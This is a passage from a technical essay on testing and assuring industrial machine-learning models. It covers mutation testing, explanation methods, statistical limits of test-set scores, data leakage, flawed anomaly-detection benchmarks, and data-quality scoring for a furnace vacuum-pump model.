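NLC also has no upper limit, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop. It adds up scores from every layer of a network, but the last layer supplied more than 89 per cent of the total in every case examined. Plain neuron coverage has none of these defects, because a neuron stays counted once any test has activated it, but it relies on the arbitrary threshold.

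Kim and colleagues recommend judging coverage measures by how they respond to test sets that differ in their ability to find faults, including faults planted on purpose. They tested one assumption behind NLC this way: that an ordinary test set must rank above a set of images altered slightly without changing any of the model's answers. Of 101 planted faults, the ordinary set exposed 44 and the altered set 46, a very small difference that runs against the assumption.

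### Planting faults on purpose

Mutation testing turns this idea into a method for judging tests. The tester makes a small change to a program, producing a mutant, and reruns the tests. If a test fails, it has "killed" the mutant. For example, changing the converter's factor from 100 to 1,000 produces a mutant that a test with 1,013.25 millibar kills but a test with zero millibar doesn't, because zero times either factor is zero. A mutant that survives all the tests shows that a test is missing.

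For a trained model, there are three things to change:

- The training data. A tester might delete a tenth of the pumping cycles, or leave one month's readings in the wrong unit.
- The training program. Typical faults are a wrong learning rate or a missing layer, which are mistakes developers really make.
- The fitted model. The tester alters some weights, or some values in the trees, after training. This is quick because it needs no retraining, but few real mistakes look like it.

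It is difficult to decide when a test has killed the mutant. An early tool, DeepMutation, counted a mutant as killed if the original got even one input right that the mutant got wrong. But as *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) points out, two networks trained on the same data can give different outputs for the same input without any fault, because training involves chance. The mutation may therefore not be the cause of a single difference.

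Suppose a team trains the pump model 20 times as usual and gets average errors between 0.9 and 1.2 millibar. It then trains 20 mutants with a tenth of the cycles missing and gets errors between 1.0 and 1.3. Comparing one model from each group could easily suggest that deleting data helps. A later tool, DeepCrime, compares the two groups as wholes. According to *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity* (2025), it uses a p-value, which indicates whether chance could explain the difference, and an effect size, which is the difference in means relative to the spread within the groups.

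Even this verdict is unstable. *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated DeepCrime's test with different sets of trained models, and 6 per cent of the tests classified healthy models as mutants. DeepCrime's test can also have the same defect as NLC. Adding inputs on which the models differ only by chance makes the groups noisier, so a mutant that the old test set killed may survive the larger one.

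One way out is to report a probability. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026) defines the killing probability of a test input t as

KP(t) = (k₁(t) + … + kₙ(t)) / n,

where kᵢ(t) is 1 if the input exposes the fault in the i-th retrained copy, and 0 if it does not. An input that exposes the fault in 14 copies out of 20 scores 0.7. The same calculation on healthy copies shows how much of that is chance.

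Retraining large networks this many times takes too long. Pei and colleagues mention a photograph classifier that took up to seven days to train on one graphics card of the time, so training 20 copies of each of 100 mutants would be impractical. A tree ensemble fitted to about 160 pumping cycles trains in seconds. Mutation testing may therefore suit small industrial models better than the networks for which researchers developed it, and changing the training data works for any learning algorithm. Mutation testing requires access to training, so a plant that buys a closed model would have to ask the supplier to do it.

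### Explanations as a form of inspection

If nobody can read the logic, a tool might at least show which inputs a prediction depended on. The usual method, SHAP, divides a prediction among the features:

f(x) = b + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₖ,

where b is the model's average prediction and φᵢ is the share that feature i gets. To calculate that share, SHAP looks at how much the prediction changes when the feature's value becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known. If the pump model predicts 4 millibar on average and 9 for today's cycle, the shares add up to 5, and the engineer can see which readings account for most of it.

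Attributions can show that a model gets the right answers in a useless way. In *AquaSense-ICS*, Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati (2026) built a small testbed for monitoring water quality, with real sensors and a simulated pipe network. A random forest, which is an ensemble of decision trees, scored 0.9998 out of 1 at classifying the data. But it only had to work out the labelling rule, because the researchers had calculated the labels from its input features to show how a common way of benchmarking misleads. On the harder task of detecting attacks in data from a later period than the training data, no model beat a rule that always answered "normal". A code review would have found nothing wrong with the forest, but attributions would reveal the problem if they put nearly all the importance on the columns that define the labels.

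One industrial example is crimping, in which a press squeezes a metal terminal onto a wire. Conventional monitors record the force during each stroke and check whether areas under the force curve stay within expert-set limits around a reference curve. Operators can see at once which part of the stroke went wrong, but comparing only a few areas may miss a subtle defect. In *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing*, Hofmann, Bründl and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 1,617 force curves to distinguish good connections from those with missing strands or trapped insulation. Its accuracy was 95.9 per cent.

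Raw attributions were of little use to an operator because importance was spread across the 500 points of each curve. In one example, the nine most important points had importance values of only 0.01 to 0.02 each, while the other 491 together had 0.66. The researchers therefore displayed the attributions along the force curve, which process engineers already divide into four phases: centring, rolling in, compression and springback. An engineer can then see, for example, whether a prediction of missing strands depends on the compression phase, when the tool squeezes the wires. To check the explanations, the researchers tested whether altering parts of the curves changed the predictions as the attributions implied, and asked experts to assess the displays. Both checks supported the explanations, but the team had produced the defects deliberately, and faults that arise in normal production may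 be less distinct.

The crimping engineers had phases to compare the attributions with, but many datasets have nothing similar. *CLAIRE* (2026) applied SHAP to SECOM, a public semiconductor manufacturing dataset whose sensors are unnamed, and found that "Feature 13" pointed towards failure when "Feature 26" was also high. This may be an important discovery about the process or an accident of the data, and only someone who knows what the two sensors measure could tell which.

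SHAP also splits credit among features that carry the same information. This is a problem for the pump model, because its 1,200 readings are a tenth of a second apart and neighbouring ones are almost identical. A crucial moment in the cycle could appear as fifty small contributions. It would be safer to add up the contributions over periods of several seconds, much as the crimping study did with phases.

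### Trees that anyone can print

An engineer might object that most of this section concerns neural networks, while many plants use tree ensembles. Neuron coverage isn't defined for trees, which have no neurons. The studies of it mostly use image classifiers, with some malware detectors and a speech model, and none of these models used plant sensor data. Because a tree is a series of yes/no questions stated in plain numbers, the engineer might suggest printing the pump model and reviewing it like any other code.

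Size is one obstacle. The ensemble of 496 trees in Chatterjee and Hallin's comparison would have up to 31,744 end points, or leaves, if each tree were six questions deep, and every prediction combines 496 of them. Another obstacle is the lack of a standard to judge the rules against. If a reviewer read all the leaves and found a rule that adds 0.03 millibar whenever the reading after 118.7 seconds is below 212.4 millibar, they would have nothing to compare it with, because nobody has ever stated what the pump model should add at that point. In the converter, "multiply by 1,000" is wrong because everyone knows the factor should be 100. The threshold monitor for crimping is easy to review because it is short and its limits refer to a reference curve that engineers have validated by destructive tests.

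Readable logic is valuable when there is a requirement to check, such as Uddeholm's rule against negative pressures. A tester can run many cycles through a neural network and hope that they include the bad ones. With an ensemble that adds up the values of its leaves, the tester can instead add the lowest leaf value from each of the 496 trees to the model's starting value. If the total is above zero, no input can produce a negative prediction. If it is below zero, the check is inconclusive, because there may be no real cycle that reaches all those leaves at once.

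## How much a test-set score proves

A few test values are enough to check the pressure converter but not a trained model, so engineers rely on sampling. They treat the held-out cycles as a random sample of the cycles the model will process in use, count the failures, and estimate the failure rate. The estimate is a range with a stated confidence, such as "fails on less than 5 per cent of cycles, with 95 per cent confidence". A pipeline can still return pass or fail, but only by comparing that range with a limit somebody has chosen.

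The estimate is valid only if the test examples are independent draws from the conditions in which the model will work, and the score doesn't show whether they are. Sixty cycles from July may not represent January, and sixty cycles from a month when the same seal was leaking are close to one cycle repeated sixty times.

### Sixty cycles without a failure

Suppose Uddeholm tests a pump model on 60 held-out cycles, counts any error above 25 millibar as a failure, and finds none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 60 cycles without a failure is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 4.9 per cent. A model with a higher failure rate would pass this test less than one time in 20, so the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 4.9 per cent. One failure in the 60 cycles would raise the bound to about 7.7 per cent. For n cycles without a failure, the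 bound is roughly 3/n.

At one cycle a day, a 5 per cent failure rate means a failure about every three weeks. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 cycles without a failure. At 300 cycles a year, the test would last ten years and leave no cycles for training. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4,700 cycles. Over those ten years the plant would also have replaced pumps and seals, so the oldest cycles would no longer represent the furnace.

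A team may instead want to know the model's accuracy, the share of cycles it gets right. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured accuracy is off by more than ε:

P(|measured − true| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

To estimate accuracy to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 cycles, which is 61 years of production. Halving the margin of error quadruples the number. The inequality is conservative because it holds for any true accuracy. If the team already knows that accuracy is near 98 per cent, the usual normal approximation requires only about 750 cycles, but that is still two and a half years of production.

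Cross-validation makes fuller use of scarce data. A team divides its 203 cycles into five parts, trains five models that each leave out one part, and tests each model on the part it has not seen. Every cycle is then used as a test once, and 203 results without a failure would suggest a failure rate below about 1.5 per cent. That figure is less reliable than it looks, because the five models share most of their training data and the model used at the furnace is usually a sixth, trained on all the cycles.

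### Thirty-two versions, one test set

The converter's tests are as convincing on the hundredth run as on the first. A model's test set, however, becomes less convincing each time a team uses it to choose between versions, because the winning version may have scored best by luck. Suppose 20 versions all have a true failure rate of 5 per cent. If their errors are independent, there is a 61 per cent chance that at least one version completes 60 test cycles without a mistake. A team that relied on that clean record would badly underestimate the version's failure rate.

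Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built a system that works out how large a test set must be and calls for a new one when the old one is used up. For a single version, the number of labelled examples is

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²),

where δ is the accepted chance of a wrong estimate. This gives about 15,000 examples for the case above instead of 18,400, because the formula guards against an error in one direction only.

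For H versions whose developers never see the results, the system replaces δ with δ/H, so that the chances of error add up to no more than δ. If the developers learn after each version whether it passed, the system uses δ/2^H. Each new version may then depend on all the earlier results, so the guarantee has to hold for every possible sequence of results. For 32 versions there are 2³², or more than four billion, such sequences, but because δ is inside a logarithm, dividing it by 2³² adds only about 22 to the numerator.

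With 95 per cent confidence, the formulas give these numbers of labelled examples:

| Use of the test set | Within 1 point | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 14,979 | 600 |
| 32 versions, results hidden from developers | 32,308 | 1,293 |
| 32 versions, pass or fail reported each time | 125,883 | 5,036 |

Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels for 32 versions reasonable for many users, because two to four engineers can label that many examples in a day at two seconds each. That may be true of photographs or chat messages, but at Uddeholm each label requires a furnace cycle, and even the 5,036 examples in the last row would take almost 17 years to collect. The system can reduce labeling by having people label only the examples on which the old and new versions disagree, but this doesn't help with the pump, because every completed cycle already comes with its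 label.

One of the system's rules would suit a plant better. As soon as a version passes, the team retires the test set and collects another. Developers can therefore see only failures from a test set still in use, so δ/H applies, which requires a smaller test set. A plant that retrains every three months would need eight years to release 32 versions, but developers usually try many variants before each release, and every variant they score on the test set counts toward H.

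The δ/2^H formula is pessimistic because it allows for a developer who deliberately tries to fit the hidden test set. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) call this its main limitation in *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps*. Ordinary developers probably overfit the test set less, though nobody can say how much less for a given team.

### The same bearing in training and test data

Data leakage is a link between inputs and labels that results from how people collected or split the data and does not exist in real use. A well-documented case is bearing-fault diagnosis, where a model uses recordings of a machine's vibration to tell whether a bearing has a damaged inner ring, outer ring, ball or cage. Each bearing also vibrates in its own way, whatever its condition. If a researcher cuts the recordings into one-second segments and shuffles them, segments from the same bearing end up in both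 the training and test data. The model can then score well by recognizing the bearing and recalling its label from training.

Earlier studies had found that accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when the test used new bearings. But holding bearings back for the test also leaves fewer for training, which could itself lower the score. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, avoided this problem by keeping each trained model fixed and changing only the test data. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen example with a particular fault a higher score for that fault than a randomly chosen example without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50 per cent, and a perfect ranking gives 100 per cent.

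In tests on bearing data from Paderborn University, a neural network that used vibration frequencies averaged 61 per cent on bearings that were not in its training data. It scored 92 per cent on its training bearings when they ran at a different speed or load, and 100 per cent both on a repeat recording under the same conditions and on the unused final quarter of the training recordings. Preparing the signal differently raised the score on new bearings to 77 per cent. Scores inflated by leakage from the training data would have given little reason to look for this improvement, because every method was close to perfect by that measure.

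Leakage can therefore lead a team to choose the wrong model as well as overestimate its accuracy. Vieira and colleagues also simulated bearings for which no classifier could exceed 90.3 per cent accuracy without leakage. With leakage, two simple models exceeded that limit. Logistic regression scored higher than a small decision tree, but the tree was more accurate on new bearings once the training data included at least four.

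The problem is common. The researchers examined 18 papers from 2025. Of these, 8 split the data at random, 9 split it by operating condition, such as load or speed, and one did not explain its method. The papers reported results ranging from above 94 to 100 per cent. The sample is small and only partly random. A few other studies, including the original one, report strong results on new Paderborn bearings. The original study reported 98.3 per cent, but Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

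Shuffled segments also inflate the sample size. In a University of Ottawa dataset, a test set of 240 segments came from 24 recordings of only 8 bearings. If the 240 segments were independent, a test with no failures would put the failure rate below about 1.25 per cent. But if a model tends to be right or wrong about a whole bearing, the effective sample size is closer to 8, and no failures in 8 examples only puts the rate below 31 per cent. For the same reason, the 1,200 pressure readings from one pumping cycle count as one example.

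The right way to split data into training and test sets depends on how the plant will use the model. A bearing model has to work after a mechanic fits a new bearing, so it should be tested on bearings left out of training. If a pump model will stay on one furnace, a fair test uses earlier cycles for training and later ones for testing, because shuffling would put cycles from the same week in both sets. If the company wants to move the model to another furnace, it has to test on a furnace left out of training. Information from the test set can also leak into training during data preparation, for instance when a program scales the readings by an average that includes the test data.

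### Failures that disappear in the average

Even with a proper split, one overall score can hide the cases the model was built for. If a share p of cycles fail, then

accuracy = (1 − p) × (share of good cycles judged correctly) + p × (share of failing cycles caught).

When p is small, the first term dominates, which is why always answering "pass" would have scored so well on the earlier code tests. This danger also arises in industry, where a model at the chemicals company Merck caught only 1.9 per cent of out-of-control batches.

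Average error has the same weakness. Suppose a pump model is wrong by 0.5 millibar on 57 good cycles and by 20 millibar on 3 bad ones. Its average error is 1.475 millibar and its largest is 20, so it meets Uddeholm's limits of 1.5 for the average and 25 for the largest, even though its predictions are far off on every cycle that should trigger an alarm.

A score that corrects for rarity can still hide poor detection of one fault if it averages over several. On the Ottawa bearings, Vieira and colleagues' best network averaged an AUROC of 93 per cent across four fault types. With thresholds set to catch 90 per cent of each fault, its alarms for inner-ring, outer-ring and ball faults each went off on 7 to 9 per cent of examples without that fault. The cage-fault alarm went off on 46 per cent of examples without a cage fault, which would make it almost useless.

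Reporting the rare cases separately shows how few of them there are. If one cycle in 20 fails, 60 test cycles contain about 3 failures. If a model catches all 3, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it catches more than 37 per cent of failures. To conclude that it catches at least 90 per cent, we would need it to catch 29 out of 29, and collecting that many failures would take about two years of cycles.

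### Random alarms at a water plant

A scoring rule can give a high score to a detector that has no skill. Researchers often test anomaly detectors on SWaT, a dataset from a water-treatment test-bed with 51 sensors. The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged readings that are anomalous) with recall (the share of anomalous readings that are flagged). Many papers first apply "point adjustment", which counts every reading in an anomaly as flagged if the detector flags at least one of them.

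Point adjustment has a practical rationale. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) argues that in a real plant it matters whether a detector notices an anomaly, but hardly matters how many readings exceed the threshold. This is a good argument for counting events, but point adjustment does so only for real anomalies, not for false alarms. As a result, one lucky hit can count as hundreds of correct readings, while a false alarm counts as one wrong reading.

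Suppose anomalies make up 12 per cent of the data and each lasts 600 readings. A detector that flags 1 per cent of readings at random has a 99.8 per cent chance of flagging at least one reading in each anomaly. After point adjustment, its recall is nearly 1, its precision is 0.93, and its F1 is 0.96. Without the adjustment, its F1 is about 0.02.

Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Position* that, with point adjustment, random guessing scored 0.963 on the real SWaT data, while the best of seven published detectors scored 0.941. Without point adjustment, random guessing scored 0.218, the best of the seven scored 0.810, and principal component analysis, an old linear method, scored 0.833. These scores are still inflated because the researchers followed the custom of choosing each detector's threshold on the test data, which no operator could do in advance. They also recommend that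 the field stop using SWaT as a benchmark because the dataset is unreliable.

*Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) still reports point-adjusted F1 alongside stricter scores, while acknowledging that it can overestimate performance. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, found a weakness in the newer scores using 250 series from another archive. A single random run seldom came close to real detectors under any of these scores. But under one of them, affiliation-F1, the best of three random runs reached 90 per cent of the best real detector's score on a quarter of the series, and the best of 41 did so on 98 per cent. Scores based on precision and recall were much less affected by this selection. A plant comparing suppliers' figures should therefore ask how many runs each one was chosen from.

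### Can simulation supply the missing cycles?

If real cycles are scarce, a plant could simulate more. A program based on the equation for the falling pressure can produce a million cycles overnight, each with a known minimum. It can include leaks that would be too risky to create in a working furnace. Because the engineer sets each leak, the program also supplies the test oracle.

Simulated cycles are good for finding faults. One negative prediction for a physically possible cycle proves that the model can break the non-negativity rule, whether the cycle was measured or simulated. Chatterjee and Hallin used 100,000 synthetic cycles to find this fault in the neural network that had scored so well on held-out data. Simulation can also show how the error grows as a leak gets worse, and whether the alarm software can handle a sensor that fails halfway through a cycle.

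It is much weaker evidence of how often a model will fail. A clean run of 100,000 simulated cycles puts the failure rate below 0.003 per cent for cycles from the simulator. If s is the failure rate on simulated cycles and r the rate on real ones, then

r ≤ s + d,

where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the furnace assign to any set of cycles. More simulation gives a better estimate of s but does nothing about d, which the plant can estimate only from real cycles. With a few hundred of those, nobody could show that d is below 0.1 per cent.

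Imitated faults can differ greatly from real ones even when the imitation is physical. Vieira and colleagues left artificially damaged bearings out of their Paderborn experiments because the dataset's creators had found that models trained on such bearings did poorly on naturally worn ones. A test score on artificial damage could likewise be a poor guide to performance on natural wear.

Synthetic data made from recordings are also limited by what was recorded. In *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications*, Peng, Khuat and colleagues (2025) review machine-learning methods for making drugs in living cells, where each run is also slow and expensive. They note that bootstrapping, which resamples existing examples, adds no diversity. Mixing features of real cycles, as Chatterjee and Hallin did, gives new combinations but is unlikely to reproduce a kind of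 leak that never occurred in the recordings. If a team makes the mixtures before splitting its data, parts of the test cycles also end up in the training set. It is safer to set the real test cycles aside first and then use synthetic ones to enlarge the training set.

Simulation can help estimate a failure rate when real records show how common each condition is. Suppose a model misses 20 per cent of simulated cycles with a certain leak, and maintenance records show that leak in one cycle out of 100. The leak then adds about 0.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The 20 per cent figure depends on the accuracy of the simulator's physics, which the plant can check against the few real leaks it has recorded. The calculation also leaves out any fault that nobody thought to simulate.

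## Data quality when the data determine the behaviour

Training and test cycles usually come from the same plant database. If a gauge reads 3 millibar too low all year, the labels in both sets are 3 millibar too low, and a model that learns them well gets a good test score. A larger test set from the same database would measure the model's agreement with the wrong labels more precisely, but it would not reveal the error.

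Data quality matters more in machine learning than in ordinary software because the data determine behaviour that a programmer would otherwise write. Renggli and colleagues describe a model as a software artifact "compiled" from data. Suppose one leaf of a simple decision tree holds four past cycles, whose lowest pressures were 9, 10, 11 and 10 millibar. The tree predicts their average, 10, for any new cycle that reaches this leaf, and an alarm set to trigger above 8 millibar goes off. A fault during a move to a new database then changes the first two labels to 0. After the next retraining, the tree predicts 5.25 for the same cycle and the alarm does not go off.

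When new training data change a model's behaviour, code review and version control for the code don't show the cause, because the training program has not changed. Vrbančič, Lahovnik and Podgorelec describe one remedy in *Quality Assurance of Predictive Models in Intelligent Systems*. Their Airly platform, which predicts air pollution at 21 measuring stations in Slovenia, keeps a snapshot of every dataset under version control next to the code, so an engineer can look up which data trained which model.

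Someone who already suspects the data can find the zeros by comparing two snapshots, but the snapshots are less useful otherwise because a month of normal operation also adds thousands of new values. Nobody can justify each new pressure reading to a reviewer, as a programmer can justify each changed line of code, so the plant needs automatic rules for which data to accept.

### Intact, correct and suitable

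Data integrity means that the stored records match what the sensors sent, with nothing lost, duplicated or altered. Data quality means that the records describe the process well. Renggli and colleagues divide quality into accuracy, completeness, consistency (whether the data satisfy the rules of their domain) and timeliness. Fitness means that the data suit the model a team wants to train or run. Usage varies, and Chatterjee and colleagues treat integrity as the broadest term, with quality as one part of it.

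The zeros in the transferred table are a failure of integrity, whereas the gauge that reads 3 millibar too low is a failure of quality, because the database holds exactly what the gauge sent. A year of intact and correct records from a furnace with a much larger chamber would still be unfit for the pump model, because a larger chamber takes longer to empty. Chatterjee and colleagues propose a system that automatically sends data to another model's pipeline or to storage, without trying to clean them, if they pass the checks for noise and missing values but fail the check for relevance.

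Data can also be unfit because they leave out something that matters. Suppose 3 in 10 cycles with the same early readings miss the target pressure because of leaks that open later. No model that uses only those readings can be right more than 7 times in 10 on such cycles, however clean the records are. The Bayes error rate is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve with the given features. Renggli and colleagues recommend estimating it before training, as a feasibility study, so that a team doesn't spend months cleaning data that could never support the accuracy it wants. They also call the rate notoriously hard to estimate from limited data.

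### What different checks catch

Suppose a plant records the pressure in a compressed-air tank, normally about 6 bar, in a column that should hold bar. Simple checks catch some faults and miss others:

| Fault | Type check: is it a number? | Range check: is it between 0 and 10? | Statistical check: does the last hour resemble earlier hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gauge sends the word "ERROR" | Caught | Not reached | Not reached |
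| The gauge sends 600 (kilopascal) for 6 bar | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| The gauge sticks at 6.1 bar | Missed | Missed | Caught, if the check looks at variation |
| The gauge reads slightly lower every week | Missed | Missed | Missed, if the earlier hours are recent |

The range check catches the kilopascal error only because the wrong unit puts the value far outside the limits. It misses the opposite mistake, such as when a gauge sends 6, meaning 6 bar, to a column that expects kilopascals and allows values from 0 to 1,000.

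Range checks are even weaker on the vacuum pump. The pressure in a normal cycle falls from about 1,000 millibar to a few millibar, so almost any value in that range is normal at some point. If the gauge switches to kilopascal, the cycle starts at about 100 instead of 1,000, and every reading stays in range. A rule for the first reading of each cycle would catch this, but someone who knows the process has to think of it.

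Statistical checks need less foresight, because they compare new data with old data and flag differences, but they can raise too many false alarms. If a plant tests each of the pump model's 1,200 readings separately, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, it should expect 12 false alarms from every healthy batch, and people soon stop reading such alarms. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) address this problem in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*. In a case study at a large technology company, their method's precision was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method. Making the checks less sensitive would also reduce false alarms, but it is risky because even subtle changes in the input can make a model behave unpredictably, as Biessmann, Golebiowski and colleagues warn in *Automated Data Validation in Machine Learning Systems*.

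### Tools for validating data

Most tools run such checks before training to keep bad data from reaching the model. *On the experiences of adopting automated data validation* (Lwakatare, Rånge and colleagues, 2021), a study with the telecoms company Ericsson, gives this as the reason for automating the checks. It also reports that data errors generally cause a significant loss of performance. Vrbančič and colleagues distinguish rules engineers write by hand from a schema, which describes each column's type, its permitted values and sometimes its statistical properties. Airly checks its data against a schema using the Great Expectations library.

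Google's TensorFlow Data Validation can infer a schema from a sample of data, and an engineer then corrects the schema. This saves work on a table with hundreds of columns, but if the sample contains a fault, the inferred schema will permit it. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) justified tools of this kind by arguing that data deserve as much care as the algorithm. *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21* (Kuppala and Witcher, March 2026) announced that Google would limit its work on TensorFlow Data Validation and related tools to security and bug fixes, updates for new versions of other software, and critical fixes from outside contributors.

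Deequ, from Amazon, lets engineers write "unit tests for data", such as checks that the pressure column is never empty and that each cycle has at least 1,200 early readings. It runs on Spark, a system that spreads the processing of large tables over many computers. According to *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*, it can also profile a dataset, suggest rules, and derive thresholds from past quality measurements. Sonatype's *deequ* page, in a public package index, lists a build for Spark 3.5, so the library is still available for fairly recent software.

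DaQL, a 2019 library, checks data for industrial models against hand-written rules. Bayram and colleagues, who were presenting a competing system, object that these rules take too much computing power on large data streams, and that Google's tools process data in batches and so respond too slowly for live use. A batch check before each retraining would be adequate for a pump that runs once a day. Their objections matter more for live predictions, where a bad reading can trigger or suppress an alarm within seconds.

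### Five dimensions and one score

The Uddeholm framework splits the stream of pressure readings into short windows and gives each window a quality score that combines five dimensions. In the formulas below, N is the number of readings in the window.

| Dimension | Printed formula | What it measures | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | NAV / N | Share of readings that an anomaly detector flags | 0 |
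| Completeness | NNV / N | Share of readings that are missing | 0 |
| Consistency | NCV / N | Share of readings that obey set rules, such as a permitted range | 1 |
| Timeliness | max \|F₁(z) − F₂(z)\| | Largest gap between the cumulative distributions of new and reference readings | 0 |
| Skewness | H((P+Q)/2) − (H(P)+H(Q))/2 | Overall difference between the new distribution P and the historical one Q, where H is entropy, a measure of spread | 0 |

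The timeliness formula is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, and the skewness formula is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Suppose half of the reference readings and 90 per cent of the new readings are below 50 millibar. If we consider only whether each reading is below 50 millibar, the timeliness value is 0.4 and the skewness value, with entropy in bits, is about 0.15. Both would be 0 if the proportions were the same.

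An accuracy of 0.9 means that the detector flagged nine readings in ten, but a reader could easily take it as good. *DQSOps* (Bayram, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the scoring method, defines consistency in words as the share of readings that break the rules, but its printed formula counts the readings that obey them. Under that formula, a higher consistency score is better.

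The metrics' names also cover more than the formulas measure. A gauge that always reads 3 millibar too low can get a perfect accuracy value because its readings do not look anomalous. Similarly, a window that arrives an hour late can get a perfect timeliness value if its readings resemble the reference.

To combine the five values, the framework standardises each one, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and then applies principal component analysis. The score is a weighted sum,

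s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄ + w₅z₅,

where the z's are the standardised values. The method chooses the weights that make s vary as much as possible from window to window, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. In matrix terms, the weights are the eigenvector of the covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalue.

The conflicting directions do no harm at this step, because reversing one dimension changes the sign of its weight and leaves the scores the same. But the sign of the whole score is arbitrary, so someone has to decide whether high or low scores mean good data. The 2025 framework rescales the scores to run from 0 to 100 and discards data below a threshold, so a high score must mean good data there. In DQSOps, good windows scored close to 0 on single dimensions. A team that combined parts of the two systems without noticing this difference could discard its best data.

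A more serious difficulty is that the first principal component captures the greatest variation in the data, which may not reflect quality. In a score based on only the shares of missing and anomalous readings, if windows with many missing readings tend to have few anomalous ones, this component is the difference between the two standardised shares, s = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. A window that is two standard deviations worse than average on both then scores 0, the same as an average window. This is harder to spot with five dimensions, so a plant that uses such a score should check the weights before trusting it.

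### A learned scorer

Calculating the formulas takes time, mostly because of the two comparisons of distributions. In the DQSOps trial at Uddeholm, calculating all five took 0.94 seconds per window, and a new window arrived every second. One computer could therefore just keep up with one furnace, but not with two. Bayram and colleagues therefore trained an XGBoost model to predict the combined score directly from the readings. The model took about a thousandth of a second per window, 819 times faster than the formulas, and its predictions explained 89% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.89).

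The scorer had to learn from windows with faults, which were rare in the real data, so the team planted some. R² was slightly above 0.5 without planted faults, about 0.9 when the proportion of faults was 20 per cent, and about 0.68 at 50 per cent. This training covers the kinds of fault the developers thought of planting, and the scorer may do worse on others.

A later version, in *Adaptive Data Quality Scoring Operations Framework using Drift-Aware Mechanism for Industrial Applications* (2024), recalculates old scores and retrains the scorer whenever it detects a change in the incoming data. Processing a whole trial took 102 seconds in its fastest setting, compared with 850 for the formulas. After such changes, the timeliness values of individual records moved by up to 0.4 and their skewness values by up to 0.3, on scales from 0 to 1. The same pumping data could therefore pass a threshold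 at one time and fail it later. The framework keeps old versions of the scores, which an auditor would need to find out why a cycle was missing from a training set.

### What filtering did for the pump model

The 2025 framework uses the scores to choose training data for the pump model. Bayram and colleagues compared thresholds of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 90. A threshold of 0 kept all the data, and 90 removed about 47 per cent. Errors fell when the threshold rose from 0 to 25, then increased as it went higher. A threshold of 90 clearly harmed the model, which they attribute to the loss of information it needed.

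With the threshold at 25, the best version, which monitored the data for changes and adapted 20 times during the trial, had an average error just under 0.51 (presumably in millibar) and an R² of about 94 per cent. The paper's "standard approach" had an average error just over 0.58 and an R² of about 93 per cent. The difference in error is a reduction of 12 per cent, which matches the improvement reported in the paper.

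It is unclear what the standard approach was. One passage describes a fixed model with no quality checks and no retraining, but elsewhere the standard approach scores the data with the formulas instead of the learned scorer. The standard approach took 801.83 seconds and the best version took 193.33, which is the fourfold cut in latency. These times fit the second description much better, because a fixed model with no quality checks could hardly have been four times slower than a version that checked all the data.

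Those times are totals for the whole trial, including time spent adapting, so they don't show how long an operator waits for one prediction. The lowest total without filtering, 81 seconds, came from a version that adapted only seven times, at fixed intervals. Stopping a bad cycle can save the crew up to 18 minutes, so a second's delay hardly matters. Speed matters mainly because a slow scorer falls behind the data stream, as it would with two furnaces.

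Both systems in the comparison that produced the 12 per cent figure seem to have used the threshold of 25, so the difference has to come from how they scored the data and adapted to change, not from filtering. The evidence for filtering comes from the comparison between thresholds, but the text gives only the direction of that difference and no percentage.

The trials in that comparison used equivalent splits into training and test data, but the paper does not specify whether the filter also removed poor data from the test sets. If it did, part of the gain at 25 may come from an easier test. The evidence of harm at 90 would then be stronger, because errors rose even though the hardest test data had been removed.

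Bayram and colleagues also support their approach with a correlation of 0.82 between data quality and the pump model's average error. Taken literally, this would mean that better data went with worse predictions. They may instead have compared the scorer's errors with the pump model's errors, in which case the figure shows that the two models tend to do badly at the same time. That could easily happen whenever the process changes, whether or not filtering helps. The data are confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis to check.

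### The scorer needs testing as well

A plant that adopts a learned scorer has another model to assure, and the anomaly detector behind the accuracy value may be a third. The scorer is much easier to test than the pump model, however, because the formulas give the expected quality score for any window in about a second, whereas nobody can look up the lowest pressure two minutes into a cycle. DQSOps uses the formulas as a test oracle. At regular intervals, it calculates the formula scores for some recent windows, compares them with the scorer's predictions and retrains the scorer if they match too poorly.

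Agreement with the formulas doesn't prove that the formulas detect bad data, but an engineer can test that separately by deleting a tenth of the readings from a good window and checking that its score gets worse. This is a metamorphic relation, like the one for colder weather, and it would expose a principal component in which two kinds of fault cancel out. Another good test would be to freeze the readings at a plausible value, since a stuck gauge produces no missing or out-of-range values.

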